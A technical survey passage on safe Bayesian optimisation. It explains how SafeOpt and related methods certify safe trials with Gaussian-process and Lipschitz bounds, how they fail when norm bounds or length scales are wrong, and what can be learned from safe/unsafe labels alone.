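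For the single reading of 1.1, take B = 2, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01. The multiplier is then 2 + √(4.62 + 9.21), or about 5.7. The margin at the tried input is 0.57, and the lower bound stays above a threshold of 0 out to a distance of 0.16. With L = 2 and the same noise limit, the Lipschitz bound certifies inputs out to 0.5. After one noisy trial, a Gaussian process can therefore be much more cautious than a Lipschitz bound.

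The Gaussian process certificate benefits from averaging, unlike the Lipschitz certificate, because it assumes that the noise averages to zero. A hundred readings at the same input, averaging 1.1, reduce the margin there from 0.57 to 0.06. But they extend the certified distance only from 0.16 to 0.17, because farther from that input most of the uncertainty comes from the distance, not the noise.

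The choice of formula matters a great deal. The original SafeOpt paper takes the multiplier to be the square root of

2B + 300γₜ·ln³(t/δ),

where B bounds the squared norm, and γₜ is the most information, in the technical sense, that t trials could give about the function. With the same numbers this comes to about 260, and even the input just tried would fail the test. Bounds that were valid but too wide to use led many practitioners to substitute a constant such as 2, which has no such theorem behind it.

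### SafeOpt, step by step

SafeOpt needs a finite grid of inputs, a kernel, a Lipschitz constant L, a threshold h and a safe seed. Each round has five steps.

1. *Confidence intervals.* At every input x, the algorithm computes the interval μ(x) ± β·σ(x) and intersects it with the interval from the previous round, so that intervals can only shrink. The ends are the lower bound l(x) and the upper bound u(x). At the seed, l(x) starts at h.
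2. *Certified set.* It certifies x' if some input x in the previous certified set satisfies l(x) − L·d(x, x') ≥ h.
3. *Potential maximisers.* These are the certified inputs whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the certified set. Any other input is certainly worse than the one with that lower bound.
4. *Expanders.* A certified input x is an expander if u(x) − L·d(x, x') ≥ h for some x' outside the certified set. If the true value at x were as high as u(x), learning it would certify x'.
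5. *Next trial.* Among the maximisers and expanders, the algorithm tries the input with the widest interval, and then updates the Gaussian process with the reading.

Only steps 2 and 4 use the Lipschitz constant L. The Gaussian process gives an interval at each input, and L extends the interval's lower end, l(x), to neighbouring inputs. LoSBO also uses L this way, but replaces l(x) with a measurement minus the noise bound.

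In this example, four inputs lie on a line, L = 2, h = 0, and the algorithm has certified the first three.

| Input | Position | Interval | Potential maximiser | Expander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 to 1.1 | yes | no |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 to 1.3 | yes | no |
| C | 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.7 | no | yes |
| D | 1.0 | not certified | – | – |

C cannot be the best input, because its upper bound of 0.7 is below A's lower bound of 0.9. But C is 0.3 from D, and 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 is positive, so a high enough value at C would certify D. B cannot certify D, because 1.3 − 2 × 0.7 is negative. The algorithm still tries B first, because B has the widest interval. Once B's interval is narrower than C's, the algorithm tries C, and if trials there raise C's lower bound to 0.62, D joins the certified set.

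An algorithm that searched only for high values would ignore C. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with such a rule, which always tries the certified input with the highest upper bound. On random functions that satisfied the assumptions, the simpler rule sometimes stopped at a local optimum because it did not test inputs with lower upper bounds at the edge of its certified set.

They also ran the algorithms on film ratings from 1 to 5, with the average rating as the safety threshold. For one user who had given *Return of the Jedi* a 5, SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the threshold. An optimiser with no safety rule made *So I Married an Axe Murderer* its fourth recommendation, which the user had rated below the threshold. Across all users, SafeOpt did make unsafe recommendations, but very rarely.

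### What SafeOpt proves

Sui and colleagues assume that f has a bounded RKHS norm, L is valid, the noise is bounded and has zero mean, and every seed input is safe. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and, after enough trials, the algorithm identifies an input whose value is within ε of the best it could safely reach.

With probability at least 1 − δ, f lies inside all the intervals in every round. If so, each l(x) is a lower bound on f(x), and step 2 adds only safe inputs by the same induction as for LoSBO.

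The second part depends on what "reach" means. Suppose an algorithm could learn f up to an error of ε at every input it has certified. Starting from the seed, it could then add every x for which some known x' satisfies

f(x') − ε − L·d(x', x) ≥ h,

learn f at the new inputs, and repeat until it could add no more. The result is the reachable set, and SafeOpt's benchmark is the highest value of f inside it, not the highest safe value anywhere.

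This set excludes better inputs on the far side of an unsafe valley and many inputs beyond a stretch that is safe by only a small margin. With L = 2, grid points 0.1 apart and ε = 0.1, an input can certify its neighbour only if its own value is at least 0.3 above the threshold. A wide enough stretch with values 0.2 above the threshold would stop the search, even though the whole stretch is safe.

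Sui and colleagues prove convergence by dividing the run into stages during which the certified set doesn't change. Within a stage, the widest interval among the maximisers and expanders shrinks. Once every expander's interval is narrower than ε, either the next trial enlarges the certified set or the algorithm has already certified the whole reachable set. Each enlargement adds at least one grid point, so the number of stages is limited.

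The resulting number of trials is the smallest t for which

t/(βₜγₜ) ≥ C·(N + 1)/ε²,

where N is the number of grid points that the algorithm could reach with exact knowledge of f, and C = 8/ln(1 + 1/s²) for noise of size s. In this formula βₜ is the 2015 paper's quantity before taking the square root. With 1,000 such points, s = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is over 170,000, and βₜγₜ makes the requirement much higher still. The theorem shows that the search eventually succeeds, but it is no guide to how long a real run takes. The drone needed thirty flights.

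### Certifying without a Lipschitz constant

SafeOpt's user must supply two descriptions of how fast f can change: the kernel with its norm bound, and the constant L. The original paper already notes that the confidence intervals could certify inputs without L, by counting an input x' as safe whenever its own lower bound l(x') is at least h.

Berkenkamp and colleagues used this rule for their drone. Because the rule doesn't use L, they needed a new test for expanders. For each certified input x, the program adds an imaginary, noiseless reading equal to u(x) to the data and recomputes the Gaussian process. If any previously uncertified input then passes the safety test, x is an expander. Each check takes a new matrix calculation, so the program checks only inputs with wider intervals than the most uncertain maximiser. It starts with the widest and stops at the first expander.

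Berkenkamp and colleagues removed the Lipschitz constant L, which they regarded as an extra quantity to tune. Without it, the kernel's settings have to encode everything the user knows about how fast safety can change. For the drone, they chose a length scale of 0.05 for both gains because they expected a change of 0.05 to 0.1 to affect performance substantially. For uncertain cases, they advised short length scales and large variances, which require more trials but lower the risk of certifying an unsafe input.

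A modified version of SafeOpt sets β, which scales the width of the confidence intervals, to 2 instead of computing it from a norm bound. It also recalculates the certified set from the latest intervals alone, so a low reading can remove inputs from the set, whereas the original SafeOpt never removes any.

### Exploring first and optimising second

In step 5, SafeOpt compares the widths of the maximisers' intervals with those of the expanders. This makes sense when one function measures both performance and safety. When separate functions measure them, the units may differ, and an interval of five degrees in temperature can't be compared with one of two newtons in gripping force.

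StageOpt, introduced by Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, avoids the comparison by splitting the run into two stages. It first tries only expanders, choosing the most uncertain one each time. It then uses any standard optimiser to search for the best input within the certified set. StageOpt certifies inputs exactly as SafeOpt does, including the use of a Lipschitz constant, and has a similar guarantee.

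The split also lets each stage use its own measurements. In a medical trial, for example, doctors could first ask only whether a treatment is comfortable and measure its benefit later.

The 2018 paper describes an experiment in which the algorithm chose patterns of electrical stimulation to a tetraplegic patient's spinal cord to improve grip. It chose no unsafe pattern in 564 trials over ten weeks. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its patterns did better than the physicians' best choice. An experiment with one patient can't establish how often such a run would fail, but it shows that people can use the method where failures cause pain.

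A separate first stage may waste trials certifying regions that don't help find the optimum. If the best input is close to the seed, mapping the whole reachable set is mostly unnecessary.

### Choosing trials by what they reveal about safety

Both algorithms consider a trial more worthwhile where the interval is wide. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022), Bottero, Luis and colleagues objected that uncertainty about f is only a proxy for uncertainty about whether inputs outside the certified set are safe. Their method directly measures how much a trial would reveal about the safety of those inputs.

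For any input z, the Gaussian process gives a probability p that z is unsafe. The uncertainty about z's label is its entropy,

H(z) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The entropy H(z) is highest when p is one half, which happens when μ(z) equals the threshold. H(z) is then ln 2 nats, or one bit. If μ(z) is two standard deviations above the threshold, p is about 0.02 and H(z) is about 0.16 bits.

The value of a trial at x is the amount by which it is expected to reduce H(z), averaged over the readings it might return. The method searches over every certified x and every z in the whole space, and tries the x from the best pair. The exact average has no closed formula, so Bottero and colleagues replace the entropy with

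ln 2 · exp(−m²/(π ln 2)),

where m is the number of standard deviations between μ(z) and the threshold. The average then has an exact solution. At m = 2 the approximation also gives about 0.16 bits.

Certification uses only the lower bound, as in the Lipschitz-free variant, so there is no L to choose. Bottero and colleagues illustrated the difference with the function exp(−x) + 0.05 and a threshold of 0. The function is safe everywhere but gets closer to the threshold towards the right. When they gave StageOpt too high an L, it soon ran out of expanders on the right. When L was too low, almost every input counted as an expander, and the algorithm wasted trials on the left, where safety was not in doubt.

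The new criterion also accounts for noise that differs between inputs. A reading from a noisy region provides less information, so it gets less weight, whereas SafeOpt and StageOpt use only the width of the interval. The method needs no grid, but choosing each point requires searching over x and z together, a space with twice as many dimensions as the original problem.

The first convergence result for this method guarantees only that if the certified set stops growing, the standard deviation inside it eventually falls below any chosen level. It doesn't establish how large the set will be by then. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, proved a stronger result for finite sets of inputs. They consider every Gaussian process with the chosen kernel whose intervals contain f and whose margins on the current set are at most ε. An input is reachable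 in one step if all these processes certify it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method eventually certifies every input that can be reached by repeating such steps.

This reachable set depends on the kernel and the multiplier, while SafeOpt's depends on L, so the two theorems guarantee convergence to different benchmarks. A user cannot tell from the theorems which algorithm would find the better input.

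The 2024 version also looks for the best input. It compares how much a trial would reveal about the highest safe value with how much one would reveal about safety, and makes the trial with the larger gain. Both quantities are amounts of information, so they share a unit, whereas SafeOpt's comparison can mix units. Bottero and colleagues still found that the 2024 version's comparison works best when performance and safety have similar scales.

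Safe trials cannot remove all uncertainty about points outside the certified set. *Transductive Active Learning with Application to Safe Bayesian Optimization* studies methods that predict values beyond an accessible region but may sample only within it. It proves that a family of these methods reduces the uncertainty to the lowest level that data from the accessible region can provide. Far from the certified set, this level can be high, and the lower bound then stays below the safety threshold however many safe trials the algorithm makes.

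## What happens when the Gaussian-process assumption is wrong?

SafeOpt relies on a lower bound on the safety function, the Gaussian process's mean minus β standard deviations. This bound can be too high for three reasons. The user may set β by habit instead of calculating it, or may calculate it from a bound B that is lower than the function's true RKHS norm. The kernel may also be unsuitable, most often because its length scale is too long, so the Gaussian process models the function as changing more slowly than it does.

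### A multiplier set by habit

Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that calculated the multiplier on the standard deviation. The drone experiments used 2, later robotics papers used 3, and one used 4. Two standard deviations cover about 95 per cent of a normal distribution, which makes these numbers look reasonable, but that percentage does not apply to a whole run on one fixed function.

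In the earlier example, the single reading is 1.1, the length scale is 1 and the threshold is 0. With a multiplier of β = 2, the Gaussian process certifies every input within 0.5 of the tried input. If the true function has a norm of 10 and equals 1 at the tried input, it can reach the threshold at a distance of 0.1 and be as low as −3.8 at a distance of 0.5. Without noise, a multiplier of 2 covers every function up to a given norm only if that norm is at most 2.

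Fiedler and colleagues tested how often the habit of using two standard deviations as an error bound fails. They generated 100 random functions with norm 10 under a squared exponential kernel. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings and fitted a Gaussian process to each set, using the correct kernel and noise level. The bound failed if the function was more than two standard deviations from the mean at any point. On average, this happened in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation of this count across functions was 3,882, so failures were rare for some functions and very common for others.

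The two versions of the paper give different input ranges for this test. The journal version gives 0 to 1, but in the preprint only the readings come from that range, and the check covers −2 to 2. If the preprint is right, many of the violations may have occurred where there were no readings.

### What the errors did to SafeOpt

A bound can fail somewhere without causing an unsafe trial, because the algorithm may never try an input there. Fiedler and colleagues therefore ran SafeOpt on 100 functions of norm 10, with 10,000 runs on each. They set each threshold slightly below the function's average value, so that only part of the range was safe. They compared SafeOpt at β = 2 with Real-β-SafeOpt, which calculates β from a norm bound B and a permitted failure probability of 1 per cent. They also ran LoSBO, which certifies inputs as safe using only a Lipschitz constant and a noise bound.

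| Method | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a failure | Runs with a failure, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
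| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

With β = 2, about 39,500 of the million runs included at least one failure. Only 2,862 of these were on the worst function, so most of the failing runs were on other functions. SafeOpt failed even though it had a valid Lipschitz constant, because it uses the constant to extend the Gaussian process's lower bound to neighbouring inputs, and that lower bound was wrong.

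With B = 2.5, 0.859 per cent of runs failed across all hundred functions, which is within the guaranteed limit of 1 per cent. But the guarantee applies to each function separately, and on the worst one the failure rate was more than thirteen times the limit. The average can therefore mislead an engineer, who has one machine with one safety function and does not know in advance whether it resembles the worst of the hundred.

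With the correct norm bound, no run failed, but almost a third never started exploring. The example with one reading of 1.1 shows why. With noise of size 0.1, the margin at the input just tried is 0.57 for a norm bound of 2, 1.37 for a bound of 10 and 2.36 for a bound of 20. The last two margins are larger than the reading, so even this input cannot be certified as safe, let alone its neighbours. Repeating the trial reduces the margin, but with a bound of 20 the input passes only after five readings. Those readings use a quarter of the twenty trials that Fiedler and colleagues usually allowed, and they certify almost no new inputs.

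Choosing a very high norm bound is therefore a poor substitute for knowing one. Fiedler and colleagues add that users cannot easily tell what counts as "very high", because they have no intuition for the norm's scale.

The performance column makes the stuck runs look better than they were. It scales the value of the final chosen input from 0 at the threshold to 100 per cent at the function's maximum. In the setup the paper describes, the seed is a random input from the unbroken safe interval that contains the maximum, so many seeds already performed well and a run that never left its seed could still score well. In a real search, the seed is often a cautious setting with poor performance, as it was for the drone.

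These failure rates are consistent with the successful experiments on real machines. Even if 4 per cent of runs fail, a few runs will probably all succeed, so a few published successes are weak evidence of hard safety. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt-type algorithms, as used in practice, behave cautiously but don't provide hard safety.

### How fair is the comparison with LoSBO?

LoSBO had no failures, almost never got stuck and had the best final performance. It also used β = 2, but only to choose trials, not to certify them as safe, so the overconfidence that made SafeOpt unsafe helped LoSBO explore.

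However, the table doesn't show what happens when LoSBO's own assumption is wrong. Its Lipschitz constant came from the true function, and Fiedler and colleagues set its noise bound at twice the real value. SafeOpt's norm bound, by contrast, was four times too low. A matching test would give LoSBO a Lipschitz constant four times too low, which would make every certified radius four times too long.

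The experiment therefore shows only that, with correct information, LoSBO explored more than Real-β-SafeOpt and was just as safe. Whether LoSBO is safer in practice depends on whether people make smaller mistakes about Lipschitz constants than about norms. Fiedler and colleagues argue that they do, because engineers can relate a maximum rate of change to what they know about a machine.

### A length scale that is too long

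A wrong length scale can do more damage than a wrong norm bound, since the norm is defined relative to the kernel. A function that is a single bump of the squared exponential kernel has norm 1 under its own length scale. Under a length scale at least √2 times as long, its norm on any interval is infinite, so no finite norm bound B is valid.

A length scale that is too long increases the norm less with Matérn kernels, a common family that allows rougher functions. With one input and the Matérn-3/2 kernel, a length scale four times too long can multiply the norm by up to 8, so a function with norm 10 may need a bound of 80.

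Fiedler and colleagues tested an error of this size with Matérn kernels by giving Real-β-SafeOpt a length scale four times too long while leaving the norm bound at 10. They report failures in 12.57 per cent of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 per cent) for the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, because the average failure rate cannot exceed the rate for the worst function. Both appear in the preprint and the journal version. Either rate would still be far above the guaranteed maximum of 1 per cent.

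They also tried a length scale five times too short, which made both LoSBO and Real-β-SafeOpt explore less well. Performance hardly changed when they used a squared exponential kernel for functions from a Matérn kernel with the same length scale. They suspect that the length scale mattered more than the choice of kernel.

The experiments support the usual advice to choose a short length scale when in doubt, but the safety proof may then also need a larger norm bound B. For the squared exponential kernel with d inputs, dividing the length scale by c can multiply a function's norm by up to c^(d/2). With one input and c = 5, a function of norm 10 may need a B of about 22. With six inputs, the same change can multiply the norm by 125, and the much larger B that the proof then requires makes it harder to certify anything as safe.

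A longer length scale speeds up exploration but raises the risk of unsafe trials, because the algorithm certifies a wider region as safe. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which tunes the settings of a radio antenna, found this trade-off in additional experiments that varied the length scale.

In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, the program usually refits the length scale as readings arrive. Many safe versions keep it fixed, and Stenger and colleagues link this to reports of safety violations from wrong settings. Fixing the length scale prevents a few misleading readings from suddenly enlarging the certified set, but it does not help if the value is wrong from the start. It is often unclear how to choose the value for a truly unknown function.

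### Why engineers cannot supply a norm bound

Mathematicians have several exact formulas for the RKHS norm. For kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, such as the squared exponential, one of them splits the function into waves of different frequencies. With one input,

‖f‖² = (1/2π) ∫ |F(ω)|² / K(ω) dω,

where F(ω) is the strength of the wave with frequency ω in f, and K(ω) is its strength in the kernel. For the squared exponential kernel, K(ω) is proportional to exp(−ℓ²ω²/2). Fast waves are extremely weak in the kernel, so dividing by K(ω) gives them an enormous weight.

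A wave whose wavelength equals one length scale adds about 370 million times as much to the squared norm as a very slow wave of the same height. Such a ripple with a height of 0.001 can therefore add roughly as much to the norm as a slow swing with a height of 19. Most sensors could not detect the ripple, and it hardly affects the Lipschitz constant, since with a length scale of 1 its steepest slope is about 0.006. An engineer must therefore rule out ripples this small to bound the norm, but not to rule out dangerous slopes.

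The norm of a simple curve also changes greatly from one kernel to another. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) lists the norms of several known functions under three Matérn kernels of increasing smoothness. For sin(2πx) between −1 and 1, the norms are 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7, although the curve's maximum slope is the same in each case. For |x|, the norm is 1.53 under the roughest kernel and infinite under the other two, because the function has a corner at zero.

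In their preprint, Fiedler and colleagues review the other formulas for the norm and find the same difficulty. One formula describes the norm as a weighted sum over the kernel's natural components. Others define it by fitting a function exactly to finitely many values. These formulas help prove theorems, but Fiedler and colleagues found no realistic case in which someone had used them to turn practical knowledge into a number for B.

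Readings can show that the norm bound B is too low, but not that it is high enough. Without noise, the smoothest function through the readings has the smallest norm of all functions that fit them, so B is too low if that norm exceeds it. Otherwise, the true norm may still exceed B, because the readings stay the same when we add any function from the space that is zero at all the tried inputs. The same problem arises with the Lipschitz constant, but engineers can often find an upper limit for it from physics.

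The claim concerns present methods, and someone may still find a way. For example, a known physical equation might limit a function's high-frequency components and so provide a norm bound for a suitable kernel. Wenzel and colleagues repeat the claim in 2026 and note that practitioners fall back on rules of thumb that invalidate the guarantees.

### Estimating the norm during the search

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the guessed norm bound with one that the algorithm recalculates after each trial. The algorithm generates 1,000 random functions from the kernel's space that fit the readings so far to within the noise. It then sorts their norms and takes a value near the top of the list as B.

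The user chooses the highest acceptable probability that the true norm exceeds B, and how confident to be that this limit holds. These two numbers determine how many of the highest norms the program can discard when it sets B. In the experiments, they are 10 per cent and 99 per cent, and a binomial calculation lets the program discard nearly 80 of the 1,000 norms, starting with the highest. The program also trains a neural network to estimate the norm, but this estimate can only raise B, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the network.

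The new assumption is that the true function's norm and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. If so, the true norm is unlikely to be higher than nearly all the others. But the true function is fixed, and the program has no access to the process that produced it. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect imposes a prior on the function. A machine whose safety function is much rougher than the random ones would violate the assumption, and the readings near the seed might not show this.

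Even if the assumption holds, the guarantee is only that a whole run is safe with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent. SafeOpt's guarantee is 99 per cent with the same δ of 0.01 and a correct norm bound.

In a test on 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too low for only two, well within the permitted 10 per cent. However, the test functions, like the random functions in the algorithm, were sums of kernel bumps with random positions and heights. The test shows that the calculation works on functions of the expected kind, but provides little evidence about other kinds.

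Another experiment used a function with a norm of 5. SafeOpt made unsafe trials when its bound on the norm was 1 and did not find the optimum in time when the bound was 25. The new algorithm found the optimum without any unsafe trials. Tokmak and colleagues then trained controllers for six simulated robots and other machines, changed the simulations, for example by adding wind to the lunar lander, and let the algorithms adjust the controllers to the new conditions. SafeOpt with a low norm bound crashed the lander, while the new algorithm improved every controller without a failure. The new algorithm also tuned a real inverted pendulum in thirty trials without a failure.

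Part of this success comes from estimating separate norms for small regions around each trial. A function's norm is often high because of its behavior in unsafe regions. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its state by a constant a at every step. If the state starts at 1 and a is 0.9999, it shrinks to about 0.00005 after 100,000 steps. If a is 1.0001, it grows to about 22,000. Such a large difference over a tiny change in a makes the norm enormous, but an algorithm that stays on the stable side doesn't need a norm that accounts for the unstable side.

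Smaller regions allow lower norm bounds and finer grids, which helped in the simulations with six and eight inputs. But the theorem applies to one region at a time, and each region's estimate has its own chance of being wrong. With three regions around every trial, plus the whole space, a run of thirty trials uses up to 91 regions, so the chance that at least one estimate is wrong can be much higher than 10 per cent.

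Wenzel and colleagues provide a firmer basis for estimating the norm when the function can be sampled freely. They fit smooth curves to increasingly dense sets of exact function values, record how the curves' norms grow, and use the observed rate to extrapolate to the full norm. For Matérn and similar kernels, theory predicts how quickly the gap between the curves' norms and the full norm should shrink if the true function is smooth enough.

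The norm estimates are very accurate. For sin(2πx) under the smoothest of the three kernels, the true norm was 64.69, the estimate was 64.73 and the estimated upper bound was 65.03. Under the roughest kernel, however, the estimated upper bound was 4.49873, slightly below the true norm of 4.49880, so a bound extrapolated from finitely many points is not certain to hold.

This method does not solve safe exploration, because it needs exact values from sampling that is already safe. It used up to 513 points for one input and 6,561 for two, whereas the drone had thirty noisy flights. Wenzel and colleagues intend it for cases such as replacing a slow control program with a fast approximation, where an engineer can run the slow program on a computer as often as necessary.

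### Sampling functions instead of bounding a norm

A year after the norm-estimation paper, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) removed the norm from the certificate. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, the user specifies a way to generate random functions, for example by adding up fixed curves with random weights. The method draws random noise for each reading, then changes the weights as little as possible so that each function passes through the readings minus that noise.

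After generating many such functions, the program finds the lowest and highest value at each input. It certifies an input if the lowest value is above the threshold. The user doesn't have to choose a kernel norm or a multiplier. The functions may also contain jumps if the user's generator produces them, which a Lipschitz constant or a standard Gaussian process cannot handle in this way.

A theorem about sampling gives the number of random functions needed. In an example with 1,000 possible inputs, the basic version required 21,338 functions, only 41 of which touched the upper or lower limit anywhere. After each attempt, a refined version counts the functions that touch a limit and uses the count to decide whether it has enough. It generated 1,877 functions in total and based its final limits on 674 of them, 28 of which touched a limit. Its limits were also narrower for most inputs.

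The certificate now assumes that the true function, given the readings, is another independent draw from the user's generator. If the generator almost never produces a sudden drop, this method will not protect a machine that has one either. Tokmak and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong generator to future research.

Their theorem covers each trial separately. With their settings, it guarantees with 99.9 per cent confidence that a given trial has at least a 90 per cent chance of being safe. If every trial had the maximum 10 per cent risk of failure, independently of the others, only about 12 per cent of twenty-trial runs would have no failures. Their run of twenty trials on a pendulum had none, so the method can be far safer than its guarantee, but one run is not enough to tell how much safer.

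*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) uses similar sampling to relax a different assumption, so that it can handle different kinds of noise. It still needs the norm to identify which trials might enlarge the certified set.

### Allowing for an unknown length scale

The methods above still require the user to choose a kernel or a generator. Capone, Lederer and Hirche deal with an unknown length scale in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2022). They start with a probability distribution over possible length scales and update it with the readings to get a range that contains the true length scale with high probability. They then use an error margin wide enough for every length scale in that range.

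A program can account for the whole range of plausible length scales without trying each one. For the squared exponential kernel with d inputs and no noise, the standard deviation under a length scale ℓ is at most (ℓ/ℓ')^(d/2) times that under a shorter length scale ℓ'. The program can therefore use the shortest plausible length scale and multiply the resulting margin by the largest value of this factor. If the plausible range runs from 0.5 to 1, that value is 1.4 for one input and 8 for six.

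The user no longer has to know the length scale, but has to supply an initial distribution over length scales. Capone and colleagues also assume that the function is a random draw from a Gaussian process with one of these length scales, so their bound is not guaranteed to hold for an arbitrary fixed function. They further assume that the function is equally smooth everywhere. If it changes slowly near the seed, readings there can make long length scales look plausible even when the function is much steeper at the boundary of the safe region.

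Researchers have made more progress on this problem in ordinary Bayesian optimisation, where a bad trial only wastes time. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause proposed in 2019 to shorten the length scale and raise the norm bound steadily during a run, so that the functions the model allows eventually include the true one. Tokmak and colleagues point out that nobody knows when this happens, and any trial before then may be unsafe. *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2026) describes newer methods that work with a finite list of candidate models. These methods limit total regret, but they can still make some bad trials while using a wrong model. Hard safety requires an adequate model before the first trial outside the seed.

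### Learning the prior from related tasks

Records from tuning similar machines can contain information about the next machine that a standard kernel cannot express. *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2022) uses such records to learn a prior for the Gaussian process. The method checks on recorded data how often the resulting confidence intervals contain the true values, then searches for settings that make the intervals as narrow as possible while keeping them reliable. On test functions and a high-precision positioning machine, the learned priors sped up safe optimisation without making it less safe.

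This replaces a guess about the kernel with evidence, but it assumes that the new machine belongs to the same population as the old ones. A worn bearing or a heavier load could put it outside that population. The number of earlier tasks also limits how much anyone can verify. Even with no failures, engineers would need about 300 independent tasks to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and few have records of that many comparable machines.

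*Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, by Li and colleagues (2024), uses data from a related task directly. A joint Gaussian process models the old and new tasks, so a safe reading in the old task raises the predicted safety of the same input in the new one. This can certify inputs far from the seed, including those in safe regions that SafeOpt cannot reach because unsafe inputs separate them from the seed.

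The certificate then depends on the correlation between the two tasks. Suppose the old safety function is known exactly, both functions have a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 0 and β is 2. If the correlation is 0.9, the process certifies an untried input in the new task whenever the old function is above 0.97 there. If the correlation is really 0.5, the old function would have to be above 3.5. A program that overestimates the correlation can certify large regions where nobody has tested the new machine. It can only estimate the correlation from inputs where it has readings from both tasks.

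## Can a classifier learn the safe set from safe and unsafe labels?

The Lipschitz and Gaussian-process certificates both use measured safety values, but many trials return only a safe or unsafe label. For example, a simulation may stop before it produces a result, a part may break, or an operator may press the emergency stop.

Sometimes the label itself takes work to obtain. In *A Classification Approach to Efficient Global Optimization in Presence of Non-Computable Domains*, Sacher, Duvigneau and colleagues (2018) used simulations to optimise a flexible hydrofoil, a kind of underwater wing. They note that a program may have to recognise a failed simulation by numerical errors that do not shrink or by an unusually long computing time.

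A classifier trained on safe and unsafe labels can learn where failures are likely, but it cannot expand the safe region without risking failure unless it has information beyond the labels.

### What a safe label leaves out

Suppose a machine has one numerical setting, which is safe up to some unknown limit. Trials at 1, 2 and 3 were all safe. These labels fit a limit of 3.01 as well as a limit of 300, so a trial at any setting above 3 might fail.

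Assuming that the safety function f is smooth does not let a learner certify new inputs as safe from these labels. The label "safe" means only that f(x) is at least the threshold h, so the lower bound on f at the tried input is h itself. A Lipschitz bound L then certifies a radius of (h − h)/L, which is zero however small L is.

A bound on the RKHS norm doesn't let a classifier prove from safe labels alone that a new input is safe, either. Suppose the safety threshold h is 0, and take a smooth function that equals 0 at every tried input and −1 at a new one. Multiplying it by a small enough positive number brings its norm under any positive bound. The scaled function still fits every safe label and is still unsafe at the new input.

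Assumptions about the shape of the safe set can imply that untested settings between trials are safe. If the set is convex, it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so safe trials at 1 and 3 show that every setting between them is safe. They don't show whether settings above 3 are safe, because the set might end there.

To go further, a learner must risk a failure or get information from another source. One such source is a warning signal, such as vibration that increases before a part breaks. Safe Active Learning, an algorithm in the survey by Kim and colleagues, relies on a numerical measure of risk taken during safe trials near the boundary.

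Another source is a person who already knows what is safe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that never observes how safe its actions were. In each round, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates an action for the current input. The paper assumes that if the agent copies an action the mentor demonstrated for an input at distance d from the current one, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most L·d lower than if it asked again.

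This assumption limits how much the risk can grow with distance, which a safe or unsafe label alone does not. If the mentor's actions are perfectly safe and L is 0.1, copying an action from a distance of 0.05 carries a risk of at most 0.5 per cent.

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The agent can do better if the mentor's policy comes from a known family that is simple enough to learn in ordinary problems, where no mistake is catastrophic. Its total extra risk compared with the mentor and the fraction of rounds in which it asks for help can then both approach zero as the run gets longer. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended this approach to agents that must also earn a high reward.

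### How many failures it takes to find the boundary

If some failures are acceptable, the number needed to learn the safe set depends on the order of the trials. Sabato, Sarwate and Srebro (2013), in *Auditing*, analysed learning when only trials with one of the two labels count against the learner. Their main example is fraud detection, where investigating an honest transaction wastes effort but investigating a fraudulent one does not. In safe exploration, the trials that count are the failures.

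Suppose 100 settings lie on a line. A binary search, which always tests the middle of the remaining range, finds the limit in at most seven trials, but all seven may fail. Starting at the safe end and moving up one setting at a time can take 100 trials but causes at most one failure. If up to k labels may be wrong, the learner must continue until it has recorded k + 1 failures.

With several inputs, the number of failures depends on the shape of the safe region and on which trials are possible. If the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes, a learner can start from a seed inside it and move outward in both directions along each axis. This locates every side with at most one failure per side, or at most 12 failures for six inputs.

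The learner can fail many more times if it may test only inputs from a fixed list. Suppose a machine is safe when its speed and its load are each below an unknown limit, and every increase in speed on the list comes with a decrease in load. For each setting on the list, there is a pair of limits under which only that setting is safe. So even if every other setting has failed, the learner can't tell whether the last one is safe, and it may have to try the whole list and fail every time.

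### Four ways to predict a label

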